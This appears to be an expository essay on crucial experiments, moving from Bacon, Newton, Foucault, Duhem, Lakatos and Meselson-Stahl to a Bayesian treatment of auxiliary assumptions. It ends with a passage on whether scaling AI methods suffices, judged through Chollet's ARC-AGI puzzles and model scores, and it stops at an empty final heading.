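# The Crucial Experiment (Experimentum Crucis): From Bacon and Newton to Disputes over AI

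## Bacon's crucial instance and Newton's prism experiment

A crucial experiment, in Latin *experimentum crucis*, is a test for which rival hypotheses predict different results, so that the outcome should decide between them. Suppose hypothesis A implies that something will happen under certain conditions, and hypothesis B implies that it will not. If an experimenter sets up those conditions and it happens, B is false, and if A and B were the only candidates, A is true.

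These two conclusions are not equally safe. Ordinary logic rules out B, provided that B really did imply the failed prediction, but A is established only if nobody has overlooked a third hypothesis. Much of the trouble with crucial experiments over the past four centuries comes from one of these two conditions, and the first already appears in the text that gave the idea its name.

### Bacon's fingerpost

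In *The New Organon* (1620), Francis Bacon set out a method for finding the causes of natural phenomena by collecting and comparing cases. He sorted the especially informative cases into types. The fourteenth is the "instance of the fingerpost" (*instantia crucis* in his Latin), named after the signposts at forks in the road. English writers translated the Latin as "crucial instance".

Bacon needed crucial instances because possible causes tend to occur together. An investigator looking for the cause of a property may find two candidates present whenever the property is, and more cases of the same sort will not help decide between them. The investigator needs a case in which the candidates separate, showing that one always accompanies the property and the other only sometimes does. Investigators occasionally stumble on such a case, but Bacon thought they would mostly have to look for one.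 Kirsten Walsh, following the historian Claudia Dumitru, gives the procedure in four steps: state what needs explaining, list the competing explanations (assumed to be all there are), derive from one of them a consequence incompatible with the others, and test that consequence.

Bacon's first example is the tides. The sea rises and falls twice a day, taking about six hours each way. Either the water moves back and forth, like water in a rocked basin that leaves one side as it washes the other, or it lifts from the bottom and sinks again, like boiling water. If it moves back and forth, high water on one side of an ocean should coincide with low water on the other. Bacon had reports from Acosta and others that high water reaches Florida and the facing coasts of Spain and Africa at the same time.

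Bacon does not accept this apparent refutation of travelling water, because a river rises on both banks at once even though its water is moving in from the sea. A great mass of water from the Indian Ocean could push into the Atlantic in the same way and raise both shores together. The hypothesis therefore survives as long as the sea is falling somewhere else at that moment. The Pacific is big enough for that, so Bacon moves the test there. If Peru and the far side of China have high water at the same time as Florida and Spain, no sea remains where the ebb could be happening, and the hypothesis must be rejected. He suggests that the convenient way to find out is to ask the inhabitants of Panama and Lima whether the tide rises on both sides of the isthmus together.

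Even then, Bacon says the verdict appears certain only "if we take it for granted that the earth is immovable". If the earth turns, the sea may fail to keep pace with it, pile up into a heap and then collapse, which would produce tides in a different way. The unmoving earth is what philosophers now call an auxiliary assumption, a further claim about instruments, conditions or theory that an investigator needs in order to derive a prediction from the hypothesis under test. Bacon saw that his verdict depended on this assumption and left it for a separate inquiry. Nearly three centuries later, the French physicist Pierre Duhem based his case against crucial experiments on the role of such assumptions.

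Bacon was less careful in the next step. He suggests that if the water lifts, a "magnetic force" may be pulling it from above. He reasons that the whole sea cannot rise, since nothing would fill the space at the bottom, so the pull must heap water up in the middle and draw it away from the shores. The surface should then be more arched at low tide than at high tide, and sounding lines in a strait would show it. If they do not, he says, attraction "must be utterly rejected". Soundings would almost certainly have shown no such arch. Bacon would then have rejected attraction because of a mistake in his own reasoning about where the water collects. Newton later showed that the cause of the tides is roughly such an attraction.

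His test of gravity has a practical weakness instead. Heavy bodies may move towards the centre of the earth by their own nature, or the earth's mass may attract them, in which case the pull should weaken with distance. Bacon proposed adjusting a clock driven by lead weights to keep the same time as one driven by a spring, then carrying the weight-driven clock up a high steeple and down a deep mine to see whether it ran slow above and fast below. The design is good because the spring gives a standard that does not depend on weight. But gravity at the top of a hundred-metre steeple is weaker by only about three parts in 100,000, and the clocks of 1620 could stray by many minutes a day, so the test could not have shown then which hypothesis was true.

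Bacon also did not expect every outcome to settle the question. In one proposed test, an unmagnetised needle is left for six or seven days on a magnetic globe whose poles point east and west, then placed on a pivot. If the needle turns to north and south, the earth must be turning it. If it does not turn, or if it loses the magnetism it gained from the globe, Bacon concludes only that the matter needs more inquiry.

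Bacon's term, "crucial instance", covered any deciding observation, whether or not anyone had arranged it. *Experimentum crucis* narrowed it to observations that someone had deliberately set up, and historians dispute who made the change. Many credit Robert Hooke, the experimental curator of the Royal Society in London. Lawson, in *Hooke's Knowledge of Optics*, describes how Hooke used the phrase in his *Micrographia* (1665) for the rainbow colours that appear in thin sheets of mica, which he thought counted against René Descartes's theory of colour. But the chemist Robert Boyle had used it in 1662, when he defended his work on air against Francis Linus of Liège. He applied it to an experiment of 1648, in which a French party carried a barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme to learn whether the weight of the air holds up the mercury.

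### Newton's two prisms

When Isaac Newton adopted the phrase, most natural philosophers thought that white light was simple and that colour came from a change to it. *Newton shows the light* (Fara, 2015) summarises the two versions of this view that mattered most to Newton. Descartes explained colour by the spin of tiny particles in an invisible medium, the aether, through which light passes as pressure. Hooke explained it as a distortion of the light pulse.

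*A Letter of Mr. Isaac Newton*, printed in the Royal Society's journal in February 1672, begins with a puzzle about shape. Newton had let sunlight into a dark room through a hole a quarter of an inch wide and passed it through a glass prism onto a wall 22 feet away. He placed the prism so that the light bent equally on entering and leaving. The patch of colour should then have been round, according to the accepted law of refraction (the rule for how far light bends when it passes between air and glass). Instead, it was 13¼ inches long and 2⅝ inches wide, a ratio of about five to one. Measured as angles, its width was 31 minutes of arc, which matches the apparent width of the sun, and its length was 2 degrees 49 minutes.

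Newton then tested ways the old law might still account for this. He sent the light through thicker and thinner parts of the glass, changed the size of the hole, and put the prism outside the shutter, but the shape stayed the same. To check whether unevenness in the glass was responsible, he placed a second prism behind the first, the opposite way round. This should have made any accidental irregularities worse, but the image came out round again. Rays from opposite edges of the sun strike the prism at slightly different angles, but he calculated that this should spread them by only about 31 minutes on leaving it, far less than the 2 degrees 49 minutes he had measured. Finally, he considered whether the rays might curve after leaving the prism, as a sliced tennis ball does in the air. He saw no curvature, and the image grew in proportion to its distance, as it should if the rays run straight.

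He then carried out the test he called the *experimentum crucis*. He fixed a board with a small hole close behind the prism and a second board, also with a small hole, about 12 feet further on. He set another prism behind the second board, with the wall beyond it. He turned the first prism slowly back and forth in his hand so that one part of the spectrum after another fell on the second hole, and watched where on the wall the second prism sent the light. Because the two holes did not move, the light always reached the second prism at nearly the same angle, so any difference in how far it bent there had to come from the light itself.

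Light from the end of the spectrum that the first prism had bent most was also bent most by the second. Newton concluded that light "consists of Rays differently refrangible", meaning that some rays by nature bend more than others. He added only later in the letter that each degree of bending belongs to one colour, that no refraction or reflection he had tried could change the colour of a well-separated ray, and that white light is a mixture of all the colours.

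Newton was very sure of his account of colour. Fara quotes two sentences, removed before printing, in which he called it "not an Hypothesis but most rigid consequence" of experiments. She also observes that it is hard to tell which two hypotheses the crucial experiment was deciding between. The experiment rules out any explanation that rests on the angle of the incoming rays, but it does not obviously refute the view that the first prism changed the light.

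### Hooke's objection

Hooke believed that, and he replied within a week. He accepted every observation, saying he had found the same in many hundreds of trials, but he denied Newton's inference. On his theory, white light is a simple pulse, and refraction splits it into disturbed parts which give the colours. Each part then keeps its own character until something restores the original motion, so a second prism should produce the result Newton saw. Hooke saw no more need to suppose that the colours were already in sunlight than that all the notes of an organ are already in the air of the bellows. He wrote that he would be glad to see an *experimentum crucis* that could make him give up his hypothesis, but that this was not one, and that he could fit two or three other hypotheses to the same facts.

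If Hooke described his own theory correctly, this objection is sound, because the rival hypotheses did not predict different results. Newton wrote on 20 February that he was glad so sharp a critic had said nothing to weaken any part of his paper. His full reply, *Mr. Isaac Newtons Answer to some Considerations upon his Doctrine*, appeared in November. In it, he said that he had laid "the whole stress" of his discourse on the crucial experiment, and he unfairly claimed that Hooke had denied it without giving a reason.

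The reply also contains a better argument, based on an arrangement in which Newton set the second prism crosswise to the first. If refraction spreads each ray out, the second prism should have spread the long image sideways and made it square. Instead, the image stayed as narrow as before and lay at a slant, at 45 degrees to both prisms. Hooke could keep his theory only by saying that a prism splits fresh sunlight but never light that another prism has already split. Newton called that unintelligible. It is awkward but not contradictory, so the crossed prisms made Hooke's theory less plausible without refuting it. Newton's own wording claims only that "at least" the light reaching the second prism must be a mixture.

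Newton and Hooke also disagreed about whiteness. When a lens brought the colours of the spectrum back together, the spot looked white, and Hooke held that the disturbed motions of the light had merged into a simple one again. Newton answered with a toothed wheel that cut across the beam, so that the colours reached the paper one after another. When the wheel turned fast enough, the paper looked white, although the colours were never on it together and so could not merge there.

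Newton's prism experiment did not require Hooke to stop thinking of light as vibration. Newton himself said that Hooke's theory would agree with his own if vibrations of different sizes produced different colours and bent by different amounts. He separately doubted that waves could travel in straight lines, but he declined to base his theory on any hypothesis about what light is.

### Whose prism?

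Other critics disputed the observations, and the nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell records two early ones. Ignatius Pardies, a Jesuit professor at Clermont, attributed the long image to rays from the two edges of the sun, but withdrew his objection when Newton pointed him to the calculation. Linus, Boyle's old opponent, maintained that the image was round in clear weather and that clouds had stretched the one Newton saw.

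Anthony Lucas, a Jesuit who taught theology at Liège, took up the question more carefully. In *A Letter from Liege concerning Mr. Newton's Experiment of the colour'd Spectrum*, Lucas (1676) agreed that the image was long but had never found it more than three, or at most three and a half, times as long as it was broad. He also described several new experiments. In one, he laid silks of five colours along a brass ruler under water. He reasoned that if colours bend by different amounts, the line of silks should look crooked, but it looked straight to him. Worried that knowing the answer might affect what he saw, he asked people who didn't know the experiment's purpose to look, and they also saw a straight line.

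In *Mr. Newton's Answer to the precedent Letter*, Newton attributed Lucas's shorter image to his prism. Lucas's prism had an angle of 60 degrees and Newton's about 63, and a larger angle gives a longer image. Newton sent measurements to prove this, but they showed that the angle explained little of the difference. At 60 degrees 24 minutes he still got an image 9½ inches long and 2 inches broad, a ratio of nearly five, and the ratio fell to about 3.7 only at 54 degrees. He conceded that the three degrees did not fully account for the difference, and suspected that Lucas had measured the angle badly or that Lucas's prism had concave sides.

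More likely, both men measured correctly. Different kinds of glass spread the colours by different amounts, even when they bend light about equally, and Lucas's glass probably spread them less. Newton never allowed for this. Opticians later used these differences to make lenses free of coloured fringes, which a London maker announced in 1758. The exact ratio hardly mattered to the dispute, since an image either three and a half or five times as long as it is broad contradicts the prediction of a round one.

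Newton would not discuss the new experiments yet. He told Lucas to try the *experimentum crucis* and leave the rest: "where one will do, what need many?" Newton argued that if the demonstration was good, nothing else needed examining; otherwise, Lucas should show where it failed.

People who tried two prisms sometimes got the wrong answer. Drawing on the historian Simon Schaffer, Allchin reports in *Newton's Colors* that the English Jesuits at Liège obtained some red from violet rays, and that the French physicist Edmé Mariotte saw tinges of red and yellow when he passed a violet ray through a second prism. Mariotte concluded that refraction can change a colour after all. Newton's side replied that the critics had used poor glass with veins and bubbles, or had let stray light from the bright sky around the sun into the beam. In the 1720s Giovanni Rizzetti of Venice set his own conditions,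 requiring that the second prism not be too far away and the slit not too narrow, and he saw yellow turn into red, green and indigo.

Fara and Allchin both see circular reasoning here, since a good prism seemed to be one that gave Newton's result. They are partly right, but the reasoning was not entirely circular. The sun has a visible width, so each colour makes its own disc on the wall and neighbouring discs overlap. A wide slit near the first prism must therefore admit several colours at once, and Newton had warned in 1672 that badly separated light would give mixed results. His theory also implies that the unwanted colours should fade as the slit narrows and the room darkens, which anyone could check without first agreeing on what makes a prism good. This was still hard to see with the glass then on sale. The University of Flensburg's *Newtonian Prisms* describes an attempt to understand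 why the experiment failed, using prisms made to the quality of the period. The problem was unexpected optical effects in the second spectrum.

Some historians now argue that Newton never meant the experiment to decide between two complete theories, and that later philosophers of science gave it that role. In their view, he wanted to show unmistakably that different rays bend by different amounts. His reply to Hooke supports this reading, since he says there that this was the experiment's purpose. The letter of 1672 fits it less well, because there Newton presents the two-board experiment after ruling out a series of rival explanations.

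Newton put off publishing his full work on light until 1704, the year after Hooke died. The Edward Worth Library's *Opticks* quotes his stated reason, a wish to avoid "Dispute about these Matters". In Newton's *Opticks*, the two-prism arrangement was the sixth experiment in a long sequence. He no longer called it the *experimentum crucis*, and he rested his argument on the whole sequence. The book finally specified the glass and the set-ups in full. But resistance continued in France, and until his death in 1727 Newton instructed his protégé John Desaguliers in how to overcome it.

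## Foucault's test of light and the objections of Duhem and Lakatos

Newton's prism experiments did not settle what light is. Newton favoured the view that it consists of streams of tiny particles, and most eighteenth-century physicists agreed with him. The rival view was that light is a wave in the aether. Christiaan Huygens developed it in the seventeenth century, and Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel revived it after 1800. In 1838 the French physicist François Arago announced a test to choose between the two views. Morizot (2023), in *De l'impossibilité de l'expérience cruciale en physique*, quotes his promise that it would settle the question "mathematically", a word Arago said he had chosen on purpose.

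### The turning mirror

Both theories explained why light bends when it passes from air into water, but they required opposite changes in speed. On the particle theory, water attracts the particles as they reach its surface and speeds them up. Their speed along the surface stays the same, so their path tilts towards the perpendicular. On the wave theory, light slows down in water. The part of a slanting wavefront that enters first falls behind the rest, which turns the wavefront and bends the light the same way. Given how much light bends, particles would have to travel about a third faster in water than in air, and waves about a quarter slower.

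The difference is tiny over any distance that fits in a laboratory. Light would take about 15 billionths of a second to cross three metres of water and return if the particle theory were right, and about 27 billionths if the wave theory were right. Arago proposed turning this delay into a displacement. His arrangement proved impracticable, but Léon Foucault carried out a modified version in April 1850.

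In Foucault's apparatus, light strikes a rapidly turning mirror, travels to a fixed mirror and returns to the first, which has meanwhile turned a little further. The returning beam therefore lands slightly to one side of its starting point, and the longer the journey took, the further away it lands. Foucault compared light that had travelled through air with light that had also passed through water. The observer saw two spots, one colourless and one tinted green by the water, but needed a magnifying glass because even a mirror that turns 800 times a second moves only a few thousandths of a degree during the journey. Pierre Duhem, whose *Physical Theory and Experiment* made this a standard case for philosophers, explains that light travels faster in water if the greenish spot lies to the left of the colourless one, and faster in air if it lies to the right. The greenish spot was on the right,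 which on this reading meant that light travels faster in air.

Foucault concluded that the "system of emission", as physicists called the particle theory, was incompatible with the facts. Morizot points out that this is more cautious than Arago's promise that the test would show what light is, because Foucault claimed only to have refuted the particle theory.

### An error somewhere

Duhem's first objection is that a failed prediction does not prove a particular hypothesis false. Nobody can derive "light travels faster in water" from "light consists of particles" alone. The derivation also needs auxiliary assumptions, here about the forces water exerts on the particles. If the prediction fails, at least one premise is false, but the experiment does not show which. Bacon had noticed one such assumption behind his test of the tides, but Duhem argued that every test of a theory in physics relies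 on a whole group of them.

In Foucault's case, the derivation relies on an assumption that could be wrong, namely that water changes only the particle's speed perpendicular to the surface. A particle that also lost enough of its sideways speed could bend towards the perpendicular and still travel more slowly in water. Nobody had a good reason to believe in such a loss, but Foucault's experiment does not rule it out. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with the experiment if they had cared to.

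The history of optics supports him. Morizot reviews four views of how light propagates that physicists held between 1637 and 1801, and for each one finds at least two authors who drew opposite conclusions about light's speed in water. Descartes and Thomas Hobbes, for instance, both explained light as pressure but disagreed about its speed. The prediction usually came from an assumption about how light interacts with matter. By 1850, however, the particle theory with a developed account of refraction was Newton's, which did require light to go faster in water. The objection therefore counts against Arago's conclusion but not against Foucault's cautious one.

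Physicists have sometimes rescued a hypothesis in the way Duhem had in mind. In polarised light the vibrations keep to one direction, and Franz Neumann had proposed which direction that was. Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should form light and dark bands where it crossed the incoming beam. No bands appeared, and Wiener declared the proposal false. Henri Poincaré replied that Wiener had assumed brightness depends on the energy of the medium's motion. If it depends instead on the energy stored in the strained medium, Neumann's proposal fits the result.

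Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, describes two cases in which the same kind of failure had different causes. In the 1840s Uranus did not follow the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that there were no further planets, and calculated where another would have to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted place. Mercury also departed slightly from its calculated orbit. Its point closest to the sun advanced by about 41 seconds of arc per century more than it should have. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, but nobody could find it. This time Newton's theory was at fault. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, gave an extra advance of about 43 seconds, within the error of the measurement.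 An astronomer in 1850 could not have known from the two discrepancies alone that they should be treated differently.

Duhem limited this objection to physics, where a researcher cannot read an instrument without relying on theory. He thought that a physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether an animal can still move has a simpler task. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went much further in 1951, arguing that people can keep believing any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. Gillies takes a position between them. He thinks the problem can arise in any science, but that only a limited set of assumptions could be at fault. For example, the many assumptions that Adams and Le Verrier relied on did not include the assumption that bees make honey from nectar.

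### A third possibility

Duhem's second objection applies even if an experiment refutes one hypothesis. In geometry, if one of two contradictory statements is false, the other must be true, but "light is a stream of particles" and "light is a vibration of the aether" can both be false. A physicist would need a complete list of possible hypotheses to prove one by refuting its rivals, and nobody can know that such a list is complete. Duhem's example of a possibility missing from the list was James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light is a periodic electrical disturbance.

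Maxwell's theory is a weaker example than Duhem suggests, because light in it is still a wave and still slows down in water. A better example came in 1905, when Einstein proposed that light carries its energy in separate packets, now called photons. These packets do not obey Newton's mechanics, so they need not speed up in water. Physicists eventually accepted that light has properties of both waves and particles, and gave up the aether. Both of Arago's alternatives were therefore wrong as he understood them.

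Foucault's measurement remained correct through all this. Cassini (2015), in *Crucial Experiments Vindicated*, argues that this is typical, because researchers can describe the result of a crucial experiment without assuming either rival theory. Cassini also distinguishes crucial experiments from decisive ones. A successful crucial experiment confirms one theory and counts against its rivals, but it may not give enough reason to accept or reject any of them. On this definition, Duhem showed only that no experiment can be decisive by logic alone.

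### Good sense

Duhem thought physicists' choices need not be arbitrary when logic leaves them open, because they can be judged by "good sense" (*bon sens*). He imagines two physicists facing a failed prediction. One keeps the main theory and adds corrections, and the other replaces a basic assumption. Neither has made a logical mistake, but others may see through good sense that one is being unreasonable. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory for years by adding corrections and extra hypotheses, while Fresnel produced one experiment after another supporting the wave theory. Biot gave up after Foucault's result. Duhem says that logic did not force him to, but that he would have lacked good sense if he had held out longer.

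Gillies infers that Duhem accepted crucial experiments in a weaker sense, since the good sense of the scientific community can make a test crucial in practice. But Duhem admits that good sense is vague and comes to different people at different times, so both sides of a long dispute claim to have it. He recommends impartiality and warns that vanity makes physicists too lenient towards their own theories.

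Duhem's own career shows how little help this advice can be. He rejected atoms, condemned relativity, and attacked Maxwell's theory, which he had used as his third possibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, he thought Maxwell had broken with earlier physics before any well-established observation required it. Gillies concludes that good sense is the right name for what physicists need, but that Duhem left it unexplained.

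### Lakatos and hindsight

The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to replace good sense with a standard that people could check against the historical record. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he argued for judging whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a "hard core". A "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and when a prediction fails, researchers change the belt and keep the core.

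Lakatos illustrates this with an imaginary planet that strays from its calculated path. A Newtonian proposes that a small unknown planet is disturbing it. When telescopes do not find one, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it. When a satellite finds no cloud, the Newtonian suggests that the cloud exists but the theory behind the satellite's instruments is false. No one gives up Newton's laws at any stage. Lakatos considers these changes legitimate because each leads to a new testable prediction. He calls a programme progressive if its changes keep adding new predictions and at least some of these come true. If the changes only explain away failures after the event, or if the new predictions keep failing, the programme is degenerating.

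For Lakatos, a research programme that loses a contest can recover by producing a new version that correctly predicts something more. People recognise the experiment as crucial only in hindsight, after a long effort has failed to bring such a recovery. In 1802 Young claimed this status for an experiment in which light from two slits forms bright and dark bands, as overlapping waves would. Physicists agreed only after Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further and the Newtonians had failed to match him.

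The 1887 experiment of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley followed a similar course. They compared the speed of light in two perpendicular directions to detect the earth's motion through the aether, and found almost none of the expected difference. Lakatos says this counted as a defeat for Maxwell's programme only after that programme had long been degenerating and Einstein's had long been advancing. In 1925 the physicist Dayton Miller told the American Physical Society that he had "overwhelming evidence" of motion through the aether, but his audience kept to Einstein's theory. The philosopher Michael Polanyi took this to show that no objective rules govern such choices. Lakatos thought the audience was rational, since one contrary result is a poor reason to abandon a programme that is doing well.

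A theory can recover after experiments seem to refute it. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, and he blamed impure samples for the many measured values that were not. Chemists improved their purification methods for decades, but chlorine's measured weight stayed at about 35.5, and in 1860 Jean Stas concluded that the idea was unfounded. The mistake was in an auxiliary assumption, that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. In the twentieth century, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which behave almost identically in chemical reactions.

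Foucault's test fits Lakatos's account less well, because physicists did not need decades to see its importance. But the wave theory had been gaining ground since Fresnel's work around 1820, so physicists already had much of the hindsight that Lakatos's account requires when Foucault ran his experiment.

The main complaint against Lakatos came from his friend Paul Feyerabend, who argued that if Lakatos tells scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, as Prout's did. If he lets them continue for as long as they like, his standard forbids nothing. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists, and that they may stay with a degenerating programme if they admit how badly it is doing. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest anyone.

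The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) reports that Lakatos left no developed answer and that his colleague Alan Musgrave tried to supply one in 1976, but it describes the problem as still open. One possible defence is that the advice applies to whole communities. A funding body can put most of its money into the progressive programme and a little into its rival, without deciding that either is finished. This gives Lakatos's standard some practical use, but it does not tell an individual when to quit, and the appraisals can be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large gains in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity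 could not explain.

### Heavy nitrogen

Other philosophers answer Duhem by questioning what he demanded of an experiment. Weber, in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments* (2009), accepts both objections as points of logic, but notes that they apply only if scientists can use only deduction. Scientists also use inference to the best explanation, preferring the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence.

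Weber's case is an experiment on how DNA is copied. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two strands twisted around each other, and that each strand can serve as a template for a new partner. Every copy would then contain one old strand and one new one. Max Delbrück doubted this, because the strands would have to untwist at enormous speed, and suggested that each copy has pieces of old and new material mixed throughout. Gunther Stent suggested that the original molecule stays whole and the copy is entirely new.

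In 1957 Matthew Meselson and Frank Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, which made their DNA denser, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. They took samples as the bacteria multiplied and spun the DNA for many hours in a salt solution, where it gathered in bands according to its density. After one generation the DNA formed a band halfway between heavy and light, whereas Stent's hypothesis implied two bands, one heavy and one light. After two generations the halfway band was still there and a light band had joined it. Delbrück's hypothesis implied instead that the halfway band would shift towards the light end without splitting. Only Watson and Crick's proposal fitted both results.

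Duhem's first objection applies to this biology experiment too. Meselson and Stahl did not know for certain what the molecules in their bands were, and they overestimated the molecules' length because their needles had broken the DNA into much shorter pieces. This happened not to matter, because the method separates molecules by density. A supporter of Stent could also have said that each heavy molecule had stuck to exactly one light molecule, which would produce the same bands. But that explanation requires an additional process that nobody had reason to expect, while Watson and Crick's proposal explains the bands without it. This difference matters in inference to the best explanation but not in deduction.

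Almost everyone accepted the result quickly, so Lakatos was wrong if he meant that experiments become crucial only after decades. Meselson was convinced, though in a comic poem he sent to Watson he allowed for "a diabolical camouflage". Duhem's second objection is harder to answer this way, because the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be false. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls this choosing from a "bad lot". Weber believes that scientists can sometimes overcome this difficulty, but they need some reason to think that the true explanation is among those they are considering.

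The first objection is weaker when the auxiliary assumptions have been tested beforehand. In *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, Mättig and Stöltzner (2018) surveyed and interviewed particle physicists before and after the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Shortly before the discovery, the physicists were divided over whether the particle would be found, but soon afterwards they agreed that some kind of Higgs boson existed. Mättig and Stöltzner call the discovery a crucial experiment in a suitable sense, and argue that a long series of earlier precision experiments had left little room for Duhem's objection.

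### Dividing the blame

Bayesian philosophers put numbers on these judgements by treating a person's confidence in a hypothesis as a probability and using Bayes' rule to work out how evidence should change it. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. If a result has probability 0.8 on one hypothesis and 0.1 on the other, the ratio is 8. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now favour the first by 8 to 1, while someone who favoured the second by 9 to 1 should still favour it, but only by 9 to 8.

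The same rule shows how to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A. In this example, the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the other, and an experiment gives a result that is impossible if both are true and has probability 0.5 otherwise. Anna begins with a confidence of 0.6 in H and 0.9 in A, and Ben begins with 0.9 in H and 0.6 in A.

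| | Anna before | Anna after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Only H true | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Only A true | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Neither true | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The result rules out the first row. It was equally probable under each of the other three rows, so they keep their proportions, and Anna and Ben divide each number by the 0.46 that remains. Anna ends with H at 0.13 and A at 0.78, so she blames the hypothesis. Ben ends with H at 0.78 and A at 0.13, so he blames the auxiliary. They saw the same result and made no mistake in reasoning, yet they now disagree about H much more than before.

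This is because the result is stronger evidence against H for Anna than for Ben. In this example, the likelihood ratio of H to its denial equals the probability that A is false, which is 0.1 for Anna and 0.4 for Ben. They could come to agree through a second test of H that relies on a different auxiliary. If both trust that auxiliary at 0.9 and the prediction fails again, Ben's confidence in H falls to 0.26 and Anna's to below 0.02. Repeating the experiment with the same auxiliary would change nothing, because every remaining row gives the repeat the same probability. Checking the first auxiliary in advance would have worked even better than a second test. If Ben had trusted A at 0.99, the first failure alone would have cut his confidence in H from 0.9 to 0.08.

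This is more precise than good sense, but it does not explain where the starting numbers should come from. In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2020) find that every proposed solution works by adding background information to logic. For Anna and Ben, that information is whatever made them trust A to different degrees.

Duhem's second objection also applies here in a new form. The example assumes that the result has probability 0.5 if H is false. In a real dispute, "H is false" includes theories that nobody has thought of, and nobody can calculate what they imply. Scientists can calculate the likelihood ratio between two theories they have stated, but the theory that the result favors may only be the better of two false ones, as the aether theory of light was in 1850.

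## Tests of whether scaling up current AI methods is enough

By 1850 physicists largely agreed on what each theory of light predicted about its speed in water. The dispute over how to build human-level AI has never had such clear predictions. One side holds that developers can succeed by refining their current methods and scaling up, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other side holds that they need some further idea before AI can do all the intellectual work that people do.

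Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues for scaling in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Large language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. Developers then apply many other techniques, but Pachocki argues that these mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, relies on scaling laws, the regular curves along which models improve as developers add computing power and data. In a talk summarised as *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, he extends them to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

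François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, is the best-known critic of the view that scaling is enough. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data, so skill alone is no sign of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, scaling gives a language model more skills but does little to improve its ability to handle unfamiliar tasks.

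Nobody has agreed on what separates a refinement of current methods from a new idea. A change in how a model is trained could count as either, and this ambiguity has kept the most famous test of the dispute from settling it.

### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The rules rely only on notions that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

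Because each puzzle has its own rule, a memorised method should not help. Language models should fail at any size if they only recombine their training data, but scores should rise as models grow if scaling produces general reasoning. For five years the results supported Chollet's view. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, while most people can solve most of them without practice.

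But the scores seemed to depend on more than the model. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations, a method few people would call intelligent. In June 2024 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. GPT-4o solved about half of a public set this way. Its earlier poor score was partly due to the auxiliary assumption that it had to answer in one go.

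In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 76% within the contest's spending limit, and 88% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Its researchers described o3 as a language model with more of the same training as its predecessor, o1, and by that description the result supported scaling. Chollet called the result a breakthrough but drew the opposite conclusion about scaling. He said no amount of extra computing power would have brought GPT-4 to this score, and he guessed that o3 was searching through possible lines of reasoning as it worked on each puzzle.

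Later figures help distinguish these readings. OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (lower is better). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists these losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. The last column gives approximate ARC-AGI-1 scores for the publicly released versions. The released o3 used less computing power per puzzle than the version in the announcement.

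| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 5% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 31% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 53% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 10% |

Better pretraining cannot explain o3's success, because o3's loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 with far more computing power, and it had a much lower loss but still solved only a tenth of the puzzles. Chollet was therefore right that more pretraining alone was not enough, at least at the sizes OpenAI had tried. But the jump from o1 to o3 suggests that scaling up worked well once the method included reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning counts as a refinement, the scaling side won. Otherwise, Chollet was right that AI needed a further idea, though researchers had known this one for decades.

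### Harder versions

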